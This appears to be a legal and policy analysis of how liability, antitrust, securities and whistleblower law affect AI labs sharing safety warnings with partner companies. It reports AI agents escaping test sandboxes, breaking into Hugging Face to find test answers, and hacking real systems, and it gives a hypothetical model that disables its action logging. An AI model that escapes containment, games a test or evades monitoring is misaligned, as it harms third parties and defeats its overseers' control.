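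Fear of private lawsuits is reasonable. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Six days later, news broke of a suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026)). A company may spend years defending such a case even if it wins.

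### The case that the risk is an excuse

Critics suspect the companies want protection from competition more than they want to share warnings. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out.

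Some antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do more of it than the debate suggests. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* collected experts' answers on whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special treatment. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition.

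Six large competitors have exchanged information about vulnerabilities through the forum for more than a year, which partly supports the critics. The advocates in Just Security cite no case in which an agency punished companies for sharing a safety warning, and they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating warnings and coordinated delays as the same thing. Coordinating a delay carries real legal risk, and only Congress could remove most of it. A lab that warns its partner about a fault in a model the partner sells faces little risk, and a short statement from the agencies, like the one in 2014, would probably reassure most lawyers.

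Competition law also does not explain what went wrong with Bing's launch or the India test, since Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed to review models together. The clearest sign that competition law closed a channel for safety information is Microsoft's departure as an observer on OpenAI's board, but Microsoft gave a different reason for leaving.

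## Lawsuits and securities rules: why companies may prefer not to know or tell

Competition lawyers worry about what a rival can learn from a safety warning, while lawyers who defend companies against injury claims worry about the record it leaves. If a model hurts someone, the victim's lawyers will ask which companies knew of the danger and what they did about it. An email from a lab's tester to a partner's engineer could be evidence on both points.

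A partner that never received an email about a safety problem has a simpler defence if it is sued. But its directors can be sued for failing to ask about an important risk, and if the partner sells the model to customers, it may be liable for a defect it didn't know about.

### When a shareholder pays for a company's harms

A company is legally separate from its owners, so a shareholder normally risks only the money it invested. Courts make exceptions in extreme cases. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test in her *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The claimant must show that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, that someone used the company for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. A claimant would fall far short of meeting that test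 against a partner with a seventh of a lab's shares and no votes.

A shareholder can still be liable for its own conduct. If it knowingly helps the company do wrong, a victim can sue it for aiding and abetting. If it sells the company's product, it may be liable as a seller, and what it knew matters much less. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable (liable without fault) for a laptop battery that another company had offered on Amazon's website and that a customer said had exploded.

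Most lawsuits over AI harms target the labs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. In November 2026, several nonprofits sued over AI agents that had acted outside human control, including hundreds that escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the defendants, but not Amazon or Microsoft. Google develops its own frontier models, so its inclusion isn't evidence that the plaintiffs blame investors.

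Some plaintiffs do leave room to add investors to a lawsuit later. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI lists "John Doe Investors 1-10" among the defendants. Lawyers use such placeholders for people or companies they can't yet identify, and replace them with real names if the evidence justifies it. An investor that received a lab's test reports would be easier to add than one that received only its financial accounts.

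### What Megan Garcia alleged about Google

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters and other roles on an app called Character.AI. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

According to Garcia's complaint, the founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it publicly. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Garcia alleged that Google still encouraged the two men to keep developing the technology, and that they began work on their startup before they left in November 2021.

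Google began supplying the startup with computing power in 2023 and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. Google answered that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting.

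On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what Google had known or done.

To win on aiding and abetting, Garcia would have had to prove that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Carelessness about warning signs is not enough. But Conway cited an earlier case in which a bank's investigator reviewed a fraudster's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity, and this supported an inference that the bank knew of the fraud. She drew a similar inference from Google's alleged internal reports on LaMDA's dangers.

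Google's help also had to go beyond routine services. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid the Islamic State group by letting its members use the site like everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its computing services to Character Technologies and that the company's app could not have existed without them.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The claim would have failed if the startup had merely used technology similar to what Google had published, but Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google.

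Google's caution in 2021 thus gave Garcia some of her best evidence. If its employees had never studied LaMDA's risks, she would have had no internal reports to cite. However, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that Conway could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021 (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). If Google had shown that it reasonably believed the dangers were under control, the inference might have failed. A company that acts on its safety research and records what it did is in a much better position than one that does the research but doesn't act on it.

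The case ended before anyone tested the allegations. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, including Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers did not disclose (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

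Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case applies less well to an ordinary investor because Google allegedly helped create the model. Still, any partner that studies a lab's model and supplies its computing power now has reason to expect plaintiffs to make the same argument against it.

### The Adams suit and Microsoft's alleged approval

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. For months he had talked to ChatGPT, which was using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, about his belief that people were spying on him and trying to kill him.

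First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco that December. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) lists the defendants as OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors. The estate's law firm, Edelson (2026), calls it the first wrongful death case against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft.

The estate alleges that Microsoft reviewed and approved GPT-4o before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported an allegation that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. The estate also accuses Altman of bringing the launch forward over the safety team's objections. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the complaint. Microsoft declined to comment at first.

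In its system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model and its tests, OpenAI credits Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The credit confirms that Microsoft's staff worked on the release, but not that they approved it or knew how long the testing had lasted. The estate may be referring to a decision by the companies' Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

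Even if Microsoft did approve the model, it could argue that knowing the tests were hurried is different from knowing that the model would feed a user's delusions. The estate could answer that a full test might have found this kind of problem. A 1969 California case gives the estate some support. The court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for carelessly giving the shoes its seal of approval. But she had relied on the seal when she bought them, whereas Adams had no such connection with Microsoft's alleged approval.

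The case has moved slowly. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT despite the bank's objection. He paused all twelve, including arguments over whether the complaints were legally valid, until a trial judge took charge of the group. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the cases as pending in May.

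Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal suit that also names unidentified investors, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that filed it. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that suit while the state case continued, Courthouse News reported. No court appears to have decided whether Microsoft approved GPT-4o or what it knew about the testing.

Musk's suit against OpenAI also left open the question of a partner's knowledge. In January 2026 the judge threw out two of his claims against Microsoft but let a claim of aiding and abetting go to trial (MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026)). The jury then found that he had sued too late.

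Partners have a stronger defence in copyright cases. Microsoft (2026) argued in September that authors could not hold it responsible for OpenAI's alleged copying just because it had built the computers OpenAI used. It said they would have to show that it encouraged the copying or supplied technology with no other use. If judges agree, what Microsoft knew will matter less in copyright cases than in injury cases.

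### When a director's or observer's knowledge counts as the investor's

A company knows things only through people, so courts need rules about whose knowledge counts. The usual US rule comes from agency law, which covers people who act for others. A court will treat a company as knowing a fact that its agent knows if the fact is important to the agent's work for the company, unless the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it from the company.

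Suppose the partner in the invented example has an observer on the lab's board. She hears about the untidy runs at a meeting but forgets to tell anyone at the partner. Her job is to watch the lab for the partner, and her contract lets her report back, so a court could well decide that the partner knew about the failures from the day of the meeting.

A designee director has a duty to the lab as well as a connection to the investor, so whether a court treats the director's knowledge as the investor's depends on what the director was free to share. Ira Weiss managed the Hyde Park funds and could tell them what he learned at FairXchange, so a court would have had little trouble treating his knowledge as theirs. Andrew Teno had promised to keep Illumina's secrets, which would normally trigger the exception. But the exception wouldn't have helped Carl Icahn, because Teno had told him the secrets.

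Reid Hoffman's duty of confidentiality to OpenAI would probably have prevented a court from assuming that Microsoft knew everything he heard at OpenAI's board meetings. The same duty would have made him less useful to Microsoft as a source of warnings.

Attributed knowledge may not be enough to prove aiding and abetting, because courts want evidence of actual awareness. They also disagree about whether a plaintiff can combine information held by different employees. If the observer knew about the untidy runs and the partner's support desk knew about customers' missing records, the partner could argue, perhaps successfully, that nobody there understood the whole problem.

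Deliberately avoiding the truth is riskier. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't escape liability for knowingly encouraging patent infringement if it believed infringement was highly likely and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts apply similar reasoning in many criminal cases. A partner that merely never asked a lab for test results would not meet this standard, but it might if it told the lab to stop sending them after a month of bad results.

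### Directors who ignore warnings

A partner's own directors have a duty that pushes them towards asking. Under Delaware's *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks to their company. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have two ways to show a breach:

- The directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting the risk to the board.
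- They had a system but consciously ignored the warnings it produced.

The shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. A Delaware judge therefore called this possibly the hardest claim in company law to win. Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, senior managers have had a similar duty within their own areas, which includes reporting serious warnings upwards.

The duty is strongest for what Delaware judges call "mission critical" risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the phrase to food safety at Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The court did not accept routine inspections and managers' general updates on operations as a defense, because neither was the board's own effort to monitor food safety.

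In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and left managers to decide when to raise it. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors worried more about publicity than about the aircraft's safety. Zurn let the case against the directors proceed, and their insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

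Model safety is almost certainly mission critical for a lab, but less clearly so for a partner. Blue Bell had a single product, and an unsafe aircraft threatened the core of Boeing's business. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell many things, so their directors could reasonably say that another company's model is one supplier's product among thousands.

However, the argument for treating it as mission critical is getting stronger. OpenAI now provides a substantial part of Microsoft's revenue, and Anthropic has contributed heavily to Amazon's reported profit. If a partner puts one lab's model into most of its products, a single fault could affect nearly all its customers. A court might then ask about the safety of the partner's AI products in general, regardless of who made the models.

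The directors could also argue that their own company broke no law. Most successful *Caremark* claims involve a company that did, as Blue Bell was accused of breaking food safety rules. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to attack its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company, but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let it break the law. Many of the new AI safety laws apply to the lab that develops a model, which makes it harder to accuse the partner's directors of ignoring their own company's legal duties.

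*Caremark* therefore gives a partner's board good reason to receive regular reports on AI safety, but little reason to demand the details. A quarterly page listing the models in use and any known incidents would probably protect the directors. In the invented example, that page might leave out the untidy runs. If it included them and the directors ignored them, the directors would become vulnerable to a lawsuit.

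### Trading on a safety warning

Insider-trading law applies to information that is both material and non-public. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how probable it is and how large its effect would be. Suppose the lab in the invented example is listed on a stock exchange, and its testers estimate a 10% chance that the fault will force it to withdraw the new model. If a withdrawal would cut the share price by 30%, the expected loss is 3% of the share price, and a careful lawyer would treat the warning as material.

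Like a board observer, a partner that receives the warning in confidence can't trade the lab's shares until the news is public. It also can't pass the warning to a fund so that the fund can trade. The partner may still use the warning to protect its customers if its contract with the lab allows it.

Someone who reveals a danger in order to expose it has some protection. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insurance executive told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, about a huge fraud so that Dirks would expose it. Dirks investigated, and some of his clients sold their shares before the public knew. The Supreme Court ruled that Dirks had not broken the law, because the executive had wanted to reveal the fraud and gained nothing personally. An engineer who warns a partner about a dangerous model has a similar motive, but she could still breach her confidentiality agreement.

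A partner's own research is different because it didn't come from the lab. Amazon could test a publicly available model, find a fault and, in principle, trade on it, unless a contract or confidential information from Anthropic prevented it. But an Amazon engineer who secretly traded on the same finding would be misusing Amazon's information.

Regulation FD, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, is meant to stop companies from giving favoured investors information before others. If a listed company's senior officials give material non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it was not.

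The rule is a weak excuse for withholding a safety warning from a partner. It does not apply when the recipient has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. It covers disclosures by senior officials and by staff who regularly deal with investors, so it would not normally cover a tester who sends a failure report to a partner's safety engineer. It restricts only what a company discloses about itself, and its list of recipients does not include government officials. It therefore would not have stopped Andy Jassy from telling the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5, even if Anthropic had been publicly listed at the time.

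The main drawback of receiving a lab's safety information is that the partner loses the freedom to trade. An investment team that plans to sell shares soon may therefore prefer not to hear from the lab. Under SEC rules, a company can defend a trade by showing that the person who made the decision did not know the information and that the company had reasonable policies to keep it from them. The partner's safety engineers could then read the lab's test results while its investment staff continued to trade. The arrangement works only if the engineers can stop a product launch without first explaining the problem to the executives who manage the investment.

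### What Anthropic's listing changed for Amazon and Google

The ban on insider trading covered Anthropic's shares even before they were listed on 19 November 2026. The listing gave shareholders far more chances to break the ban, and brought in rules that apply only to public companies.

| Subject | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Anthropic chose what to publish | Anthropic must file annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notice of certain events |
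| Private briefings for shareholders | Regulation FD did not apply | Shareholders who might trade must agree to confidentiality first, or Anthropic must publish |
| Effect of a safety scare | Investors might wait months for a new share valuation | The share price can fall within minutes |

Anthropic does not have to publish every worrying test result. US law imposes no general duty to disclose material information. A company must report what the SEC's forms require and avoid statements that mislead by leaving something out. The forms require a company to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but they have no similar item for a model that behaves badly in testing.

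Amazon and Google have some legal protection because their shares in Anthropic are non-voting. US securities law can make a company's controllers liable for its false statements to investors, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic, which has given its founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Their lack of votes probably also exempts them from rules that make large shareholders report their holdings publicly and hand back profits from short-term trades. Both companies would weaken their protection if they began to direct Anthropic's release decisions, but asking to see test results would not have the same effect.

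Amazon and Google must also think about their own share prices. Anthropic contributes so much to Amazon's reported profit that a serious warning about Claude could be material to Amazon's shareholders. An Amazon executive who learns of such a warning may have to postpone selling Amazon shares.

### What partners tell their own shareholders

Listed companies describe their main risks in their annual reports. The partners' reports covering 2024 gave much more detail about the money involved in AI than about any lab's safety. Microsoft warned that poor AI practices by Microsoft "or others", which would include OpenAI, could harm people and society, but it did not assess OpenAI's testing. Amazon discussed Anthropic mainly in its financial notes, where it described its investment and its agreement to supply computing services. Google's parent, Alphabet, warned that AI products could cause harm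 and lead to legal claims, but it did not discuss Anthropic's safety.

A shareholder reading these reports could learn that AI might go wrong, but not whether the partner had reviewed a lab's models or had any right to review them. The companies may have considered such details too small to matter to their overall results, though that is harder to believe of Amazon now. Amazon and Alphabet are due to publish their reports for 2026 in early 2027, their first since Anthropic's listing.

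A company that knows little can more safely give investors general warnings. In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

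The same could happen to a partner that warns investors that AI models "may" evade monitoring when its engineers already have a lab's report of a model doing so. If the fault is important enough, the partner has to rewrite the warning or risk a lawsuit, while a partner that never saw the report can keep the old wording.

### Does it pay to ask?

On balance, the law gives a company that only owns shares in a lab reason not to ask about safety. The company is unlikely to be liable for harm it didn't know about, and having detailed test results would restrict its trading and give plaintiffs something to cite. Its directors can meet their oversight duty under *Caremark* with a modest reporting system.

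A partner that sells the lab's model has more reason to find out about its faults. An injured customer may be able to sue the partner under product liability law whether or not it knew of the fault, so ignorance could leave it liable for an accident it could have prevented. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product under that law, but Conway was willing to treat Character.AI as one where the claims concerned the app's design.

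The lab also has a reason to give its distributor a full account of a fault, because doing so may reduce the lab's own liability. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn the public by warning a knowledgeable buyer and reasonably relying on that buyer to pass the warning on.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell the labs' models, so they have more to gain from asking about those models' safety than from staying ignorant, provided they act on the answers. The incentive is much weaker for products that a lab sells directly, such as ChatGPT. If Microsoft had never reviewed GPT-4o, the Adams estate would have had less reason to sue it, and a ruling against Microsoft could lead other investors to avoid such reviews. A ruling that protected partners who reviewed a model carefully and recorded their objections would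 encourage partners to take part in reviews.

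## Routes around management: employees, regulators and the public

An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger can take the concern to the board, a regulator or the public. If the danger is in another company's model, the employee also has to work out which company's managers are responsible for it. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to work that out after finding what he considered a weakness in DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI developed and Microsoft used in its Copilot Designer.

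### Shane Jones's three months

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he had found a way past some of DALL·E 3's safeguards. They told him to file a report in Microsoft's system for security incidents as well. Microsoft closed the case the same day, replying that the system covered threats to its own network and accounts and suggesting that he try OpenAI's website. GeekWire published the reply. Jones wrote to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and received no reply.

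On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3. He addressed it to the three directors and to Microsoft as the board's observer, a role OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier. He told his managers about the letter, and his own manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete it at once and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it. He later wrote that the explanation never came and that he did not know whether Microsoft had given the letter to OpenAI's directors (Jones, 2024, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*).

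In January 2024 fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and press reports linked them to a group that used a Microsoft image tool. On 30 January Jones wrote to three members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated his technique and found that it did not get past their safety systems. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, so the warning had probably reached the lab, though nobody had told Jones.

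The companies may have been right about the technique, but by then Jones had also complained that harmless prompts could produce harmful images. The prompt "car accident" once produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. OpenAI had described the model's tendency to sexualise women in an account it published in October 2023, so Microsoft did not need Jones to discover it. According to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Jones said that ChatGPT's users would not get the same images, because the two companies add different safeguards to the model. If so, OpenAI had dealt with much of the problem in its own product while the problem persisted in Microsoft's.

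Jones described the images on an internal Microsoft forum in February, in a post that received more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC and to the committee of Microsoft's board that handles public policy. Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board a year earlier, was a member of the committee. Jones asked the committee to investigate the removal of his LinkedIn letter and the marketing of Copilot Designer. He also complained that reports sent to Microsoft's address for AI problems went to five people and received no tracking number. A senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him that they did not reach the product team.

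Microsoft changed the product within two days of these letters, more than three months after Jones's first report. By 8 March it had blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", and the tool refused to draw teenagers with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool could still produce images of violent car crashes. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* reports that Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring. Publicity seems a likelier cause, because Jones had described the assault-rifle images in his February post, where he said he had already reported them.

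### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Many of these laws are written for people who report their own employer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection:

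- Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a developer breaking its published safety rules.
- A "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a listed danger, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes. The law does not protect an employee who reports the concern to a partner company.

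SB 53 is part of California's employment law, so it generally protects only people with Californian employment contracts. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and some unpaid advisers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A tester from an outside firm may have less protection than the lab's own staff despite knowing as much about a model.

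The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, the self-employed, individual shareholders, directors, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. It has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers information about any organisation the person deals with through work, including their employer's partners. It also forbids retaliation against the person's employer, so a lab could not lawfully punish a partner commercially because one of the partner's engineers had made a protected report.

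The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken EU law or very probably will. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. If whistleblowers go public, the directive protects them only in some circumstances, for example if an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

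Even if both laws had been in force, neither would clearly have protected Jones for posting his letter on LinkedIn. He worked for a company based in Washington State, he had researched DALL·E 3 on his own initiative, and offensive images are not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. An engineer who did the same in Dublin would have had to connect the images to a breach of EU law and, normally, report to an authority before posting on LinkedIn.

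### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

The law limits confidentiality agreements mainly when someone wants to talk to the government:

- The SEC bars companies from using an agreement to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it.
- A 2016 federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.
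- SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.
- The EU directive overrides confidentiality duties if the person has reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

The two federal rules do not cover warnings to a partner or to the public. People who want to warn the public often resign first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). But employees usually remain bound by confidentiality after they leave. A partner can learn from a resignation that someone inside the lab is worried, but does not get the evidence a safety engineer would need.

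Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the India test public, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

### A partner's engineer with a concern about the lab's model

Suppose an engineer at the partner company in the invented example is preparing the lab's model to run on the partner's servers three weeks before the model's release. She gives it some messy office tasks and sees it switch off the program that records its actions. Her manager says the model is the lab's responsibility and tells her to get on with her work.

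SB 53 probably does not protect a partner's employee at all if she works in Seattle, and it fits her case poorly even if she works in San Francisco. The partner may itself be a frontier developer, but a covered employee's warning has to concern danger from her own employer's activities. She could argue that hosting the model is one of those activities, but missing activity records fall far short of a danger on the scale of 50 deaths.

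California's general whistleblower law may help her more. It protects employees who report suspected violations of law, and a state appeals court held in 2013 that this applies even if someone other than their employer committed them. She would need a reason to think the lab had broken a law, for instance by ignoring a promise in its published safety rules to investigate such behaviour. But she has seen only the behaviour, and does not know that the lab's testers saw it in 14 of 200 untidy runs.

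If she works in Dublin, the EU directive covers her even though the model belongs to another company. She could tell the AI Office that she suspects the lab has not properly assessed a serious risk, and her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for it. But the directive normally gives an authority three months to tell her what it has done, and the model comes out in three weeks.

The fastest route is still through the two companies. The agreement between them is unlikely to prevent this, because telling the lab about its own model reveals none of the lab's secrets. But the employee lacks permission to speak for the partner, so she should send her manager a short written account that includes the exact tasks, copy in the partner's head of safety, and ask the head of safety to forward it to the lab. A written report is harder to ignore, and it would help her prove retaliation if her manager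 later removed her from the project.

### Reports that labs must make to governments

A partner may also benefit from a warning that the lab is legally required to give someone else. The table lists the main duties.

| Law | What the lab must provide | Deadline | Recipient | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | State leaders may see reports; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
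| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from the lab's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another schedule the lab sets | Office of Emergency Services | Partners and the public cannot |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Report of a safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Partners have no right to see it |
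| EU AI Act | Report of a serious incident, for the most capable models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of a model's capabilities and limits | Before companies build on the model, with updates | Companies that build on the model | Partners can; the public has no right to |

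The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have signed, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

None of these laws requires the lab to send its partner a copy of an incident report. According to CalMatters (2025), SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may omit what a company calls trade secrets. A partner could still ask for a contract term requiring the lab to tell it when the lab has filed a report and which model is affected. That information would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

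California's portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents from "members of the public and frontier developers", so a partner's employee can use it. When labs release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which partners can read at the same time as the public.

### What companies that build on a model must be told

The AI Act's documentation duty is the only one in the table that a lab owes directly to its partners. It has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The lab must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties.

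The Act's minimum list is mostly technical. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, its size and design, the formats it accepts, how to connect it to other software, and where its training data came from. Test results are on a separate list of information that developers of the most capable models must be ready to show the AI Office. A lab could therefore complete the partner's document without mentioning the 14 failures in 200, although a partner could argue that the failures reveal a limit it needs to understand.

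A partner that thinks the document is inadequate can ask for more information, and under the code of practice the lab should normally supply whatever the partner needs for those purposes within 14 days. If the lab refuses, the Act lets a company that builds on the model file a complaint with the AI Office. That gives Microsoft or Amazon a formal way to reach a regulator without an employee taking a personal risk. But a partner that depends on the lab for its products would probably complain to the lab's executives many times before going to the regulator.

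### Did partners hear about the escaped agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found flaws in a software service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test answers.

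OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May finding was. By 8 July OpenAI had told the software company JFrog about one of the flaws in its service. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. CTech reports that the two companies did not communicate about the intrusion until around 20 July.

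The public therefore heard about the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role about a day before everyone else. JFrog heard about the flaw in its software much sooner, because OpenAI could report it through the usual process without understanding what its agents were doing.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 23 and 24 July it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In one case a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, although Claude's instructions said they were offline. Anthropic notified Irregular,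 the company that ran the test environment, and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. It told the public on 30 July.

Irregular therefore had three days' notice. There is no sign that Microsoft, Amazon or Google had any. OpenAI's account does not mention Microsoft, and Anthropic's does not mention Amazon or Google, though either lab could have warned its partners privately. OpenAI could argue that Microsoft had no urgent need to know, because the incident did not affect customers' data or how its products worked.

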